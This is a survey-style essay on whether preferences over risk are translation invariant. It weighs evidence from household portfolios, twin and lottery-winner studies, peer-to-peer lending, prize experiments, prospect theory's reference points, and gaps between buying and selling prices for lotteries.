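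Chiappori and Paiella (2008), in *Relative Risk Aversion Is Constant*, reached the same result with Italian panel data. They estimated a small and statistically insignificant elasticity.

However, these households may not have chosen their portfolios afresh each time. If a household with 50 in stocks and 50 in cash receives another 10 in cash and does nothing, its risky share falls to 45.5 per cent, as translation invariance requires. If its stocks gain 10 instead, its risky share rises to 54.5 per cent. A household that does nothing can therefore appear to satisfy translation invariance or to violate it, depending on where the money came from.

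Brunnermeier and Nagel found a great deal of inertia, about 0.75 on a scale from 0 (households rebalance immediately) to 1 (they never rebalance). The estimate was still about 0.65 among households that reported buying or selling stocks. Some of the measured inertia may be due to trades that people forgot to report.

To allow for slow adjustment, they also checked whether a change in wealth predicted how the risky share changed over the following two or five years. Households that were slowly returning to a fixed sum in stocks would sell some after a gain, so their risky share should fall. Instead it rose slightly. The largest estimate implied that a 10 per cent increase in wealth would raise a risky share of 50 per cent to 50.4 per cent. Errors in reported savings would bias this estimate upwards, but the bias would have to be large to hide the fall that translation invariance predicts after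 capital gains.

### Twins with different savings

Richer households hold a larger fraction of their savings in stocks than poorer households. This alone doesn't show that becoming richer makes people take more risk, because people who tolerate risk well may be more likely to become rich.

Calvet and Sodini (2014) dealt with this problem in *Twin Picks* by comparing Swedish twins, who share much of their upbringing and some or all of their genes. They used government records from 1999 to 2002 on 8,394 pairs in which both twins' households owned risky assets. On average, these households held 54 per cent of their liquid savings in such assets. The richer twin usually held a higher fraction, with an elasticity of 0.196 to 0.224. The result was nearly the same for identical twins, and it also held for those who met at least twice a week.

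The table shows what these estimates imply for a household that starts with 100 in stocks and 100 in cash and then becomes 10 per cent richer.

| | Risky share | Sum in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Translation invariance | 45.5% | 100 |
| Constant relative risk aversion | 50% | 110 |
| Brunnermeier and Nagel, 1984–1999 | 49.9% | 109.7 |
| Calvet and Sodini, elasticity of 0.224 | 51.1% | 112.4 |

The two studies disagree about whether relative risk aversion falls with wealth, but they find similar changes in the sum people hold in stocks as their wealth changes. Both results are far from translation invariance, which implies that this sum stays the same.

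One explanation for the twins' behaviour is that households first set aside enough safe money to maintain their usual way of life, then invest a fixed fraction of the rest in risky assets. If a household has 120,000 and sets aside 20,000, the elasticity of its risky share is 20,000/100,000 = 0.2. If it has 1.2 million and sets aside the same sum, the elasticity is only 0.017. As this explanation predicts, Calvet and Sodini found that the elasticity falls sharply as households get richer.

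Comparing twins does not remove every difference in taste. The correlation between twins' risky shares was only 0.185, so many pairs invested very differently. If one twin had always been bolder, and had earned more from stocks as a result, he would now have both more wealth and a higher risky share. This could explain part of the positive elasticity. But differences in taste would have to explain the whole gap between the estimate of 0.2 and the −1 implied by translation invariance to reconcile the two.

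Following the same household over time removes fixed differences in taste, but the results depend on which changes in wealth the researcher uses. Calvet and Sodini report that earlier work on Swedish households found no effect on the risky share from changes in wealth due to income growth and inheritances, but a positive effect from changes due to investment returns. Paya and Wang's *Wealth fluctuations and investment in risky assets* took account of pensions in a study of British households and found that the conclusion about their attitude to risk also depended on how wealth was measured.

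### Lottery winners

The economist Christopher Carroll wrote that the ideal experiment would "exogenously dump a large amount of wealth on a random sample of households". Lotteries come close. Chance decides who wins, so winners and losers with the same tickets should have the same tastes on average. Winners also learn nothing about the future of the stock market from their prize.

Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues (2021), in *Windfall gains and stock market participation*, linked Swedish lottery players to government records. Among players who owned no stocks, a $150,000 prize raised the probability of owning some by 12 percentage points. Prizes had no discernible effect on whether existing owners stayed in the market.

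If preferences are translation invariant, a household that can afford stocks but doesn't want them should still not want them after winning a lottery prize. A fixed cost of entering the market doesn't change this, because the prize changes neither that cost nor the benefit of entering, measured in money. But winners who start buying stocks may not be evidence against translation invariance, since some may have had no savings to invest before they won.

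Most winners still stayed out of the market. A standard life-cycle model of saving predicted that many more would enter, even when the researchers assumed that entering cost as much as $31,000. They concluded that pessimism about stock returns was a major reason winners stayed out. Someone who expects no excess return will hold no stocks at any level of wealth, whatever their attitude to risk, so these households reveal little about whether risk aversion changes with wealth.

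A second study, *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences* (Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, 2023), found that among players who owned stocks before the lottery, each $100,000 won reduced the risky share of their portfolios by about 5 percentage points. The drop was immediate and lasted at least four years, so it was not just a delay in investing the money.

A fall in a household's risky share does not by itself show that its preferences are translation invariant. The size of the fall depends on the household's starting wealth, even if it buys no stocks. Suppose a household has 500,000, half of it in stocks, and leaves 50,000 of its prize in the bank. Its risky share falls from 50 to 45.5 per cent. If it had started with 50,000, again half in stocks, the share would have fallen from 50 to 25 per cent.

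The researchers found that the winners put 14 to 31 per cent of the increase in their financial wealth into risky assets. Under translation invariance, they would have put in none of it. Their behaviour fell between keeping the sum in risky assets constant and keeping the share constant.

### Future earnings as part of wealth

The falling share does not have to mean that relative risk aversion rises with wealth. Most people's largest asset is their future earnings, which they cannot sell or borrow against. In the twin study, households had average financial wealth of about $47,000 and expected future earnings worth about $761,000.

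Suppose a household has constant relative risk aversion and would put 30 per cent of its wealth into stocks if all of it were savings. It has savings of 100,000 and fairly safe future earnings worth another 100,000. It puts 30 per cent of the total into stocks, which is 60,000, or 60 per cent of its savings. If it then wins 100,000, it raises its stockholding to 90,000, which is 45 per cent of its savings. The share of its savings in stocks falls although its relative risk aversion has not changed.

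Under translation invariance, the household would still invest 60,000 after the prize, and its risky share would fall to 30 per cent. Safe future earnings are also a sure sum, so counting them does not explain why winners buy more stocks. With exponential utility, even uncertain earnings do not affect the investment as long as they are independent of stock returns. If earnings and returns are correlated, the household adjusts its investment to hedge its earnings, by an amount that does not depend on its savings.

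Some Swedish prizes came in monthly instalments, which add to future income rather than current savings and so allow another test. With constant relative risk aversion, the household in the example would raise its investment to 90,000 and its risky share to 90 per cent. Under translation invariance, neither would change. Briggs and colleagues report that evidence from the 2023 study closely matches the prediction that extra future income raises the risky share.

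They also compared their main estimate with predictions from two versions of a life-cycle model. The version with constant relative risk aversion and future earnings predicted that a $100,000 prize would reduce the risky share by more than 10 percentage points. Adding spending habits, which make people want to protect their usual consumption, reduced the predicted fall to 5.2 points, close to their estimate.

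### Lenders whose houses lost value

All these studies infer attitudes to risk from portfolios, so a change in beliefs can look like a change in risk aversion. If the household with a = 0.00001 comes to expect an excess return of 4 per cent instead of 5, it reduces its investment from 125,000 to 100,000. People often lose money and become more pessimistic in the same months.

Paravisini, Rappoport and Ravina (2016), in *Risk aversion and wealth*, tried to separate the two. They studied 2,372 people who lent money through Lending Club, an American website that divides each loan among many lenders. The site sorted loans into 35 risk classes and published an interest rate and a default rate for each.

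The researchers used the portfolio formula to infer *a* from each lender's choices. If a lender chooses optimally, the extra return she requires on a loan equals *a* times the sum she invests in it times the variance of the part of its return that is unrelated to the market. The researchers knew the other quantities, so they could solve for *a* without knowing what else she owned. The average *a* was 0.037 per dollar.

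Comparing different lenders gave almost the opposite answer from following the same lenders over time:

| Comparison | Elasticity of absolute risk aversion | Elasticity of relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Richer and poorer lenders | −0.074 | 0.93 |
| The same lender as local house prices fell | −2.85 | −1.85 |
| Translation invariance | 0 | 1 |

Lenders with twice as much wealth were only 5 per cent lower in absolute risk aversion, which is close to translation invariance. But when a lender's own wealth fell by 10 per cent, her absolute risk aversion rose by about 35 per cent. Both results can be true if the lenders who started out richer also had more cautious tastes. A researcher who compared only rich and poor lenders would have wrongly concluded that wealth hardly affects choices.

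Beliefs also changed at the same time. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the premium lenders required for market risk rose from 5.7 to 8.9 per cent. This would have distorted a study based on risky shares, but the method uses only risk specific to each loan. The method does assume that lenders believed the published default rates. To check this, Paravisini and colleagues compared loans that people chose themselves with loans the same people chose using the site's optimization tool, which relies on those rates. The two sets of choices gave similar estimates of each person's risk aversion.

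The size of the second elasticity is still uncertain. The researchers did not observe each lender's losses, so they used house prices in the lender's postal area instead. Where house prices fall, people may also worry more about their jobs, and unless their utility is exponential, that worry can make them more cautious even if their wealth stays the same.

### Experiments with real prizes

Offering rich and poor people the same bets tests translation invariance on fixed sums instead of shares. Binswanger (1981), in *Attitudes Toward Risk*, did this with 330 people in six villages in India. They chose among eight options, from a safe payment to a coin toss with the highest expected payoff and the greatest risk. In the largest game with real money, the safe option paid 50 rupees and the riskiest paid 200 or nothing. The riskiest option's expected payoff was more than an unskilled worker earned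 in an average month.

Wealthier villagers were slightly less risk averse. The estimated elasticity of absolute risk aversion with respect to wealth was −0.32, so doubling a villager's wealth would lower absolute risk aversion by about 20 per cent. But the estimate was imprecise. The range within two standard errors of it, from −0.96 to about 0.3, includes 0, the value translation invariance requires, and only just excludes −1, the value for constant relative risk aversion.

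The size of the prizes had a much clearer effect. Average absolute risk aversion fell from 0.052 in a game with a safe payment of 5 rupees to 0.009 in the 50-rupee game. If villagers had added the prizes to their wealth, a few dozen rupees more in prizes should have affected them about as much as a few dozen rupees more in wealth. But even with the estimate most favourable to this idea, −0.96, Binswanger calculated that a villager would have to be more than 10,000 rupees richer for wealth to have the same effect as less than 100 rupees in prizes.

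The true gap is even larger. Binswanger calculates a rise of 1.79 in the logarithm of wealth and reads it as an increase of nearly 80 per cent, but it means that wealth becomes six times as large. For a typical villager with 13,000 rupees, that is an increase of about 65,000 rupees.

Charles Holt and Susan Laury studied prize size in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). People made ten choices between a safer option that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. Both options had the same chance of paying their higher prize, which rose from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last. On average people chose the safer option about five times. When the experimenters multiplied the prizes by 20 and paid them in cash, the average rose to about six.

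Exponential utility cannot explain such a small increase. A person with a = 0.2 makes five safe choices when the prizes are small and nine when they are 20 times as large. With the larger prizes, she prefers the riskier gamble, which pays $77 or $2, to the safer one, which pays $40 or $32, only if the chance of the higher prize is above 99.9 per cent.

But this does not refute translation invariance itself. Suppose a person values a gamble at 70 per cent of its expected value plus 30 per cent of its exponential certainty equivalent with a = 1. Her preferences are translation invariant, and she chooses the safer option five times with the small prizes and six times with the large ones. Experiments that change only the size of the prizes can reject exponential utility, but they do not test how choices respond to wealth or to a sure sum added to both options.

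### Do people add their wealth to the prizes?

Binswanger's result suggests that people in experiments largely ignore what they own. Andersen, Cox and colleagues tested this in *Asset Integration and Attitudes Toward Risk* with Danish participants whose personal wealth they could measure. They found partial integration, meaning that participants behaved as if they added some but not all of their wealth to the prizes.

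A woman with logarithmic utility faces the bet that pays 100 or 0. Her certainty equivalent depends on how much of her wealth she counts, as the table shows.

| Wealth she counts | She owns 10,000 | She owns 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 49.88 | 49.94 |
| 1 per cent of it | 41.42 | 44.95 |
| A fixed 100, whatever she owns | 41.42 | 41.42 |

If she counts everything, the bet is so small compared with her wealth that she is almost risk neutral, and doubling her wealth changes her valuation by only 0.06. If she counts a fixed sum, her wealth has no effect at all. In both cases, rich and poor people with her utility function would make much the same choices in an experiment, even though that function does not have constant absolute risk aversion. A small effect of wealth in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence for translation invariance.

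Partial integration also helps to reconcile the laboratory experiments with the portfolio studies. A household's wealth is hard to ignore when the household is deciding how to invest it, but nothing reminds a villager of the value of his land when he chooses between two coin tosses.

### How large is the error?

Translation invariance does not accurately describe household portfolios, but it can still give nearly correct answers, depending on the size of the risk and how much wealth changes. The table shows the premium a person would pay to avoid an even chance of winning or losing a given sum.

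| | Win or lose 1,000 | Win or lose 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, wealth 100,000 | 5.00 | 13,397 |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth 110,000 | 4.55 | 12,020 |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth 200,000 | 2.50 | 6,351 |
| Exponential utility, a = 0.00001, any wealth | 5.00 | 12,011 |

Suppose an analyst fits exponential utility to a client with logarithmic utility and wealth of 100,000, which then doubles. For the small bet, the analyst now overstates the premium by 2.50, which is half the predicted premium but only a quarter of 1 per cent of the sum at stake. The error leads to a wrong prediction only if somebody offers the client insurance for between 2.50 and 5.00. For the large bet, the analyst overstates the premium by 5,660, more than 11 per cent of the sum at stake.

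The large bet also shows an error unrelated to changes in wealth. Starting from 100,000, the client ends up with either 50,000 or 150,000. His absolute risk aversion is three times as high at 50,000 as at 150,000, so no exponential function fits his utility well over the whole range. The fitted function understates the premium by 1,386.

Investment decisions follow the same pattern. The household with relative risk aversion of 2 and savings of 200,000 should put 125,000 into the stock fund. If its savings grow to 220,000 and it keeps the sum at 125,000, it holds 12,500 too little, which by the same approximation as before is equivalent to losing about 28 a year for certain. If its savings grow to 2 million and it still holds 125,000, the equivalent loss is about 25,000 a year. For small changes in wealth, the loss grows roughly with the square of the change, so ignoring changes in wealth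 does little harm from one year to the next but can lead to large losses over a lifetime.

### Why insurance studies still assume invariance

Economists often estimate risk aversion from insurance records, which list the policies on offer, each customer's choice and later claims, but rarely the customer's wealth. If they assume exponential utility, they don't need to know wealth, because it doesn't affect the choice. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (2018), by Levon Barseghyan and colleagues, surveys this kind of research.

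Take a driver who has a 5 per cent chance of an accident and must choose a deductible, the part of any loss that he pays himself. He can pay extra to reduce it from 500 to 250. With exponential utility, the most he would pay is

(1/a)·[ln(0.95 + 0.05·exp(500a)) − ln(0.95 + 0.05·exp(250a))].

His wealth cancels out of the formula. With a = 0.001, the formula gives 17.82, compared with an average saving of 12.50. If he buys the lower deductible for 17.82, a researcher can infer that his a is at least 0.001.

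With constant relative risk aversion, the researcher would need to know the person's wealth. An absolute risk aversion of 0.001 corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 100 if the person owns 100,000, and of 1,000 if he owns a million. Both numbers are implausibly high. This is an instance of the problem with small bets known from Rabin's theorem.

In this setting, the assumption only requires a, the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, to stay about the same across the outcomes of a single policy. Researchers can let a differ between customers, so they need not assume that rich and poor drivers are equally risk averse. For someone with 100,000 and constant relative risk aversion, losing 500 raises a by about half a per cent. When a changes this little, the exponential function closely approximates almost any smooth utility function.

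The estimate is unreliable when researchers apply it to the same customer at a very different level of wealth, or to much larger risks, where exponential utility implies absurdly cautious choices.

Some data sets contain enough choices by each person to test the assumption. For choices that are consistent with expected utility, *Bounding risk aversion* (April 2026) calculates bounds on each person's absolute and relative risk aversion. The width of the bounds shows how much risk aversion must vary to explain the choices. If the width for absolute risk aversion is zero, a single exponential utility function can effectively explain them all. If it is positive, no such function can, so the person's absolute risk aversion must change with income.

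## Do choices change when payoffs are shifted across a reference point?

Evidence about wealth tests one reading of translation invariance, and subtracting the same sum from every option tests the other. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that such a subtraction can reverse the choice most people make when it turns gains into losses.

### The same totals, opposite choices

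Kahneman and Tversky gave two groups of people hypothetical choices in Israeli pounds, when a typical Israeli family had a monthly income of about 3,000. Each problem began with an imaginary gift.

| | Problem 11 (70 people) | Problem 12 (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sure option | Gain 500 | Lose 500 |
| Risky option | Even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing | Even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing |
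| Chose the sure option | 84% | 31% |
| Chose the risky option | 16% | 69% |

Once we add the gift to the payoffs, both problems offer a sure 1,500 or an even chance of 2,000 or 1,000. People who added the gift would choose the same way in both problems, whatever their attitude to risk. If the two groups were alike, at least 53 per cent of people would have chosen differently in the two problems.

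Most people apparently ignored the gift. Someone who always ignores money she already has satisfies the wealth reading of translation invariance. But without the gifts, Problem 12 is Problem 11 with 1,000 subtracted from every payoff, so a person whose preferences are invariant to shifts in the offer must choose the sure option in both problems or the risky option in both. The typical answers are therefore consistent with the wealth reading but violate invariance to shifts in the offer.

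### How the value function produces the reversal

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people count gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. They consider it psychologically unrealistic that someone offered a $20 bet on a coin toss would compare her total wealth plus $20 with her total wealth minus $20 (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984).

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated a value function for gains and losses. For their median participant, a gain of x had a value of x^0.88, and a loss of x had a value of −2.25·x^0.88. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. Because the exponent is below 1, a second gain or loss of 100 matters less than the first.

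Suppose a woman ranks bets by the average of these values. The coin bet that pays 100 or 0 has half the value of a sure 100, so its certainty equivalent c solves c^0.88 = ½·100^0.88, which gives c = 45.5. The table shows the same calculation for other fair-coin bets, all with outcomes 100 apart.

| Outcomes | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or 600 | 550 | 549.7 | 0.3 |
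| 0 or 100 | 50 | 45.5 | 4.5 |
| −25 or 75 | 25 | 3.8 | 21.2 |
| −50 or 50 | 0 | −11.7 | 11.7 |
| −75 or 25 | −25 | −27.6 | 2.6 |
| −100 or 0 | −50 | −45.5 | −4.5 |

A translation invariant order would give all six bets the same premium. Her premium is positive for bets that can only win money, because the value function is concave over gains, and negative for bets that can only lose money, because it is convex over losses. The premium is largest for some of the bets that can either win or lose money, because only those bets combine gains with losses, and losses count 2.25 times as much.

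If their payoffs are multiplied by ten, the bet that gains 100 or nothing and the bet that loses 100 or nothing become the risky options in Problems 11 and 12. The woman values the chance of gaining 1,000 at 455, so she takes the sure 500 instead. She finds the chance of losing 1,000 as bad as a sure loss of 455, so she takes that chance rather than lose 500 for sure.

These calculations leave out the theory's probability weights. With the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the premium becomes 12.6 for the bet on 0 or 100, 11.2 for −50 or 50, and −9.2 for −100 or 0. The premiums for gains and losses therefore differ even more.

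Estimates of loss aversion vary between studies. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates and found an average factor of about 1.96. Using that factor instead of 2.25 would lower the premium for winning or losing 50 from 11.7 to 10.1.

### Does the reversal replicate?

Kai Ruggeri and many co-authors (2020) repeated most of the 1979 study online with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They adjusted the sums to local incomes, so the imaginary gifts of 1,000 and 2,000 became about $2,000 and $4,000 in the United States. Each participant answered both problems, which appeared in random order among the other questions.

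The contrast between Problems 11 and 12 appeared in all 19 countries. Most effects in the study were smaller than in 1979, and the choices were again hypothetical. The sample was young and well educated, with a median age of 29.

Some other results were less consistent. In one comparison, people chose between a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, then between the same chances of losing those sums. Kahneman and Tversky's finding that preferences were opposite for gains and losses replicated in only 16 per cent of countries, because most groups had no clear preference in either case. But this comparison changes the sign of every payoff instead of subtracting a common sum. The two operations have the same effect on an even chance of 1,000 or nothing, but not on unequal chances, so the weak result does not count against the evidence from Problems 11 and 12.

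In *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (2020), Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues tested a shift with real money. The participants were 77 students in Rotterdam, and the experimenters paid two people in each session according to one of their choices. Both versions of the choice led to the same final sums, either 11 euros for sure or a roughly even chance of 22 euros or 1 euro.

| Extra payment | Safe option | Risky option | Chose the safe option |
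|---|---|---|---|
| 11 euros | No change | Win 11 or lose 10 | 78% |
| 1 euro | Gain 10 | Gain 21 or nothing | 62% |

The payoffs in the second version are 10 euros higher than in the first, and fewer people chose the safe option. The value function predicts that the shift makes the risk more attractive. With even chances, the woman would find the first bet as bad as losing 2.15 and would refuse it. She would value the second at 9.55, only slightly less than the sure 10.

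The effect is much smaller than the one in Problems 11 and 12. The payoffs also cross the reference point differently in the two experiments. Problem 12 turns a choice among gains into a choice among losses, while the Rotterdam experiment compares a bet that can lose money with one that cannot.

Shifting payoffs has produced a different result when all of them remain gains. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe experiments by James Cox, Vjollca Sadiraj and others in which 41 German students chose between a sure sum and an even chance of 110 euros more or 100 euros less. The sure sum ranged from 3,000 to 110,000 euros, and the researchers arranged for a casino to provide a small but real chance of these payments. At every level, most students chose the sure sum.

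The majority choice was therefore the same even when every payoff rose by more than 100,000 euros. The value function alone does not explain this if the students counted all the payoffs as gains. At a sure sum of 3,000, it gives a risk premium of about 0.2, well below the bet's average gain of 5. The woman with Yaari's translation invariant preferences, however, would refuse the bet at every level. Alternatively, the students may have treated the sure sum as their reference point, and so regarded the possible drop of 100 as a loss.

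### What explains the refusal of small bets?

Bleichrodt and colleagues also used their experiment to find out why people refuse small favourable bets, which Rabin had shown is hard to explain with expected utility. When offered an even chance of winning 11 euros or losing 10, 88 per cent of the students refused.

Students might refuse because they give too little weight to the better outcome, as in Yaari's theory. The researchers therefore measured the probability that each student treated as one half when all payoffs were gains. The average was 63 per cent. They then offered each student the bet again, with that student's measured probability as the chance of winning. With a 63 per cent chance of winning, the bet gains 3.23 euros on average. Someone with Yaari's preferences should accept it, but 74 per cent still refused.

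People may weight probabilities differently for losses than for gains, so the researchers also found the chance of winning at which each student gave the probabilities of a gain and a loss equal weight. This chance averaged 52 per cent, and 87 per cent of the students refused a bet adjusted to it. Their value functions were nearly straight over such small sums, but they gave losses about twice the weight of gains.

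Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of the refusals in their experiment. The evidence for loss aversion is good, but 62 per cent of the students still chose the safe option when the researchers described all the payoffs as gains. Some may have treated the sure 10 euros as their reference point, and others may simply have disliked the risk.

This kind of loss aversion does not lead to Rabin's absurd refusals of large bets. The woman with the 1992 value function refuses the small bet whatever she owns, but she accepts a bet with even chances of losing 764 or winning more than about 1,920. But because she brackets narrowly, she can still choose dominated combinations.

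### Earlier wins and losses

A person's reference point does not always move as soon as her wealth changes. After a loss, she may still compare her position with what she had before. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson asked people to imagine having just won or lost $30.

| Earlier result | Choice | Took the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | No change, or an even chance of winning or losing $9 | 70% |
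| Lost $30 | No change, or an even chance of winning or losing $9 | 40% |
| Lost $30 | A sure $10, or a one-in-three chance of $30 | 60% |

The first two rows offer the same bet to people whose wealth differs by only $60. Under the wealth reading, translation invariance implies that the earlier result should not affect their choices. Expected utility of total wealth cannot plausibly explain the difference either, because $60 is a tiny part of most people's wealth.

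The value function explains some of these answers if people combine the earlier result with the new one. A person who has lost 30 may be offered a choice between a sure 10 and a one-in-three chance of winning 30. Winning 30 would bring her back to zero, while the sure 10 would leave her 20 down. With the 1992 value function, she prefers the one-in-three chance, though she would prefer the sure 10 if she had not already lost 30.

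The same calculation does not explain the other two rows. After a win, the bet of 9 leaves a total gain of 39 or 21. The woman is then almost risk neutral but would still refuse the bet by a small margin, whereas most of Thaler and Johnson's participants accepted it. After a loss, she would accept by a small margin, but most participants refused.

Thaler and Johnson concluded that people combine earlier gains and losses with new ones only in some cases. Gamblers who have just won treat the winnings as the casino's money, so losses hurt them less until the winnings are gone. In *Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020), this means that losses up to the size of an earlier gain count at face value. If losses otherwise count 2.25 times as much as gains, an even chance of winning or losing 9 normally has a value of −5.6, but a value of 0 after a gain of 30.

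Thierry Post and colleagues studied much larger stakes in *Deal or No Deal?* (2008). In the television game of that name, a contestant opens briefcases to find out which prizes remain, and a banker repeatedly offers a sure sum to stop playing. They found that contestants became less risk averse after the game had gone much worse or much better than they expected.

A Dutch contestant called Frank saw the average of his remaining prizes drop from about €102,000 to about €2,500 in a single round. When only prizes of €10 and €10,000 remained, the banker offered him €6,000, about €1,000 more than their average. Frank refused and won €10. A risk-averse person would have taken the offer whatever had happened earlier. But if Frank still compared his prospects with the large prizes he had recently hoped to win, €6,000 may have felt like a loss.

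Television contestants are not a random sample, and one man's decision is weak evidence. The pattern across contestants is more informative because they played for real money and chance determined which briefcases they opened.

### Losses on paper and losses already paid

Earlier studies disagreed about whether people take more or less risk after a loss. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, proposed that the answer depends on whether the loss has been realized, meaning the money has changed hands. In his experiments, people avoided risk after a realized loss but took more risk after the same loss on paper.

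Merkle and colleagues repeated his main experiment with 203 people. Participants could bet up to 2 euros on each of four throws of a die. One number out of six paid seven times the stake, so each euro bet returned about 1.17 euros on average. After the third throw, the experimenters either settled the result in cash or left it as a paper gain or loss. They then compared how much people bet on the fourth throw.

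| Earlier result | Extra bet if the result stayed on paper |
|---|---|
| Loss, in Imas's experiment | 38 cents |
| Loss, in the repeated experiment | 16 cents (not statistically significant) |
| Gain, in the repeated experiment | 22 cents |

Settling the result does not change what anyone owns or what the last bet can pay. A person with fixed preferences over final wealth should therefore bet the same amount in both cases, even if her preferences are not translation invariant. The difference in bets suggests that settling the result changed the reference point.

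In almost all cases, people with a gain on paper bet no more than they had won. Merkle and colleagues interpret this as betting with the house's money. But a single win on a 1-euro bet nets 6 euros, so the 2-euro betting limit would often have prevented people from betting more than their winnings.

The effect depends on the kind of bet. In two further experiments with 304 people in total, Merkle and colleagues used bets with a higher chance of winning and a smaller prize, and found no significant difference between paper and realized results. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also found little difference when the bets had a small chance of a large loss. Her participants took more risk after gains and less after losses. Bets with a rare, large prize produce different results, perhaps because they offer a chance to win back an earlier loss.

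Investors also seem to treat realized losses differently from realized gains. *Fully Closed Individual Responses to Realized Gains and Losses* studies mutual funds that closed and returned their investors' money, so the investors did not choose when to realize their gain or loss. Whether they had gained or lost affected how readily they reinvested. Neither taxes nor ordinary portfolio adjustments explain the difference.

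### Where is the reference point?

These explanations are hard to test if a researcher can choose the reference point after seeing the result. Markowitz noticed the problem in 1952. His theory of gambling used a person's customary wealth as the reference point, but he had no formula for calculating it when it differed from present wealth. Columbia University's *Reference Point Effects* lists several possible reference points, including what people have, what they would get if they did nothing and what they expect.

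Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, tried to infer the reference point from choices. They asked 139 students and employees at a university in Moldova to make 70 choices between bets with up to four outcomes. One in three participants played out one of their choices for real money, and their mean winnings were more than half the average weekly salary. The researchers estimated how many people followed each of six rules for setting the reference point.

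Suppose a person chooses between the coin bet, which pays 100 or 0, and a bet that pays 75 with probability 1/4 and 25 otherwise.

| Rule for the reference point | Reference point in the example | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | What she had before the choice | 30% |
| The largest sum she can be sure of getting | 25 | 30% |
| The bet itself | Each bet's own random payoff | 20% |
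| The smaller of the two highest payoffs | 75 | 10% |
| The expected value of each bet | 50 for the coin bet, 37.5 for the other | 6% |
| The most likely payoff | 25 | 1% |

The status quo and the largest sure sum remained the most common rules when the researchers changed their statistical model. But the estimates for individuals were often uncertain. Participants gave the same answer to a repeated choice only 69 per cent of the time, and 32 of the 139 participants did not clearly fit any one rule.

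Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, in *Reference Point Formation*, compared the status quo with what participants expected their peers to earn on average and with what the experimenter said he expected participants to earn. The status quo was again the most common reference point, though people differed.

If someone always uses the status quo as her reference point, adding the same sum to every payoff can turn losses into gains and change her choice, which violates translation invariance. Under the other five rules, the reference point rises by exactly the sum added, so her gains, losses and choice stay the same. Baillon and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of people follow one of these five rules.

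The experiment does not show that two thirds of people have translation invariant preferences, because all its payoffs were positive and it did not test shifts that turn a payoff into an actual loss. Problems 11 and 12 do, and most people violate invariance there. People may also use one reference point when comparing prizes and another when a choice could cost them money they already have.

### Ownership as a reference point

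The same idea can explain why people ask more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay to buy it. The two prices are equal under a monotone, secular and translation invariant order, but they can differ widely for someone who measures gains and losses relative to what she owns.

Consider the woman with the 1992 value function and the ticket for the coin bet. If she has no ticket and pays b for one, she gains 100 − b on heads and loses b on tails. She is just willing to buy when

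(100 − b)^0.88 = 2.25·b^0.88,

which gives b = 28.5.

If she already owns the ticket, it can serve as her reference point. This approach follows a theory that Robert Sugden published in 2003, in which the reference point can itself be random. If she sells the ticket for s, she is better off by s on tails, when the ticket would have paid nothing. On heads, she loses the 100 it would have paid and has only s instead. She is just willing to sell when

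s^0.88 = 2.25·(100 − s)^0.88,

which gives s = 71.5. If she owns nothing and can choose between the ticket and a sure sum as a gift, the sum that makes her indifferent is 45.5. The three prices differ only because she counts gains and losses from different starting points.

In an experiment published in 1984, Jack Knetsch and J. A. Sinden gave some participants a lottery ticket and others $2, then offered to swap one for the other. Few people wanted to trade. Since the researchers had assigned the tickets and money at random, about half should have wanted to trade if ownership had no effect on their preferences.

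In 2002, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 experiments. The average selling price was about seven times the buying price across all goods, including environmental ones, and about twice the buying price for lotteries. The woman's selling price is 2.5 times her buying price, so loss aversion can account for a gap as large as the one for lotteries.

Wealth effects are usually too small to explain a large gap between selling and buying prices. For a person with logarithmic utility and 10,000 in savings, the two prices of the coin bet differ by less than 0.001. Her selling price would be twice her buying price only if she owned about 16, less than a sixth of the prize. Few participants in these experiments have so little compared with the sums they are betting.

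### Is the gap a preference or a product of the procedure?

Experimenters often ask people to name a price and then draw a random offer. If the offer to a seller is above her stated price, she sells at the offered price. Stating her true value is best for her, because her stated price determines only whether she sells, not how much she receives. But people who are used to bargaining may state a price above their true value when selling and below it when buying.

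In a 2005 experiment, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler explained the procedure to participants in detail, gave them paid practice with lotteries and kept their decisions anonymous. When participants then bought and sold mugs, the gap between buying and selling prices disappeared. Plott and Zeiler concluded that earlier gaps could be due to misunderstandings about the procedure.

Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Sugden repeated the experiment in 2011. They also found no gap for mugs, but they found one for the lotteries, both in their own data and in Plott and Zeiler's practice rounds. Plott and Zeiler replied that they had designed those rounds to teach the procedure, not to measure a gap. The dispute matters here because lottery tickets, unlike mugs, are random payoffs, and better instructions have not clearly removed the gap for them.

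Jonathan Chapman and colleagues raised a different problem in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think* (2017). They asked a representative sample of 3,000 American adults to name a buying price and a selling price for a lottery, with real payments. The two prices had a slightly negative correlation, so people who named a high buying price did not tend to name a high selling price. In earlier experiments with students, the correlation was around 0.15 to 0.2.

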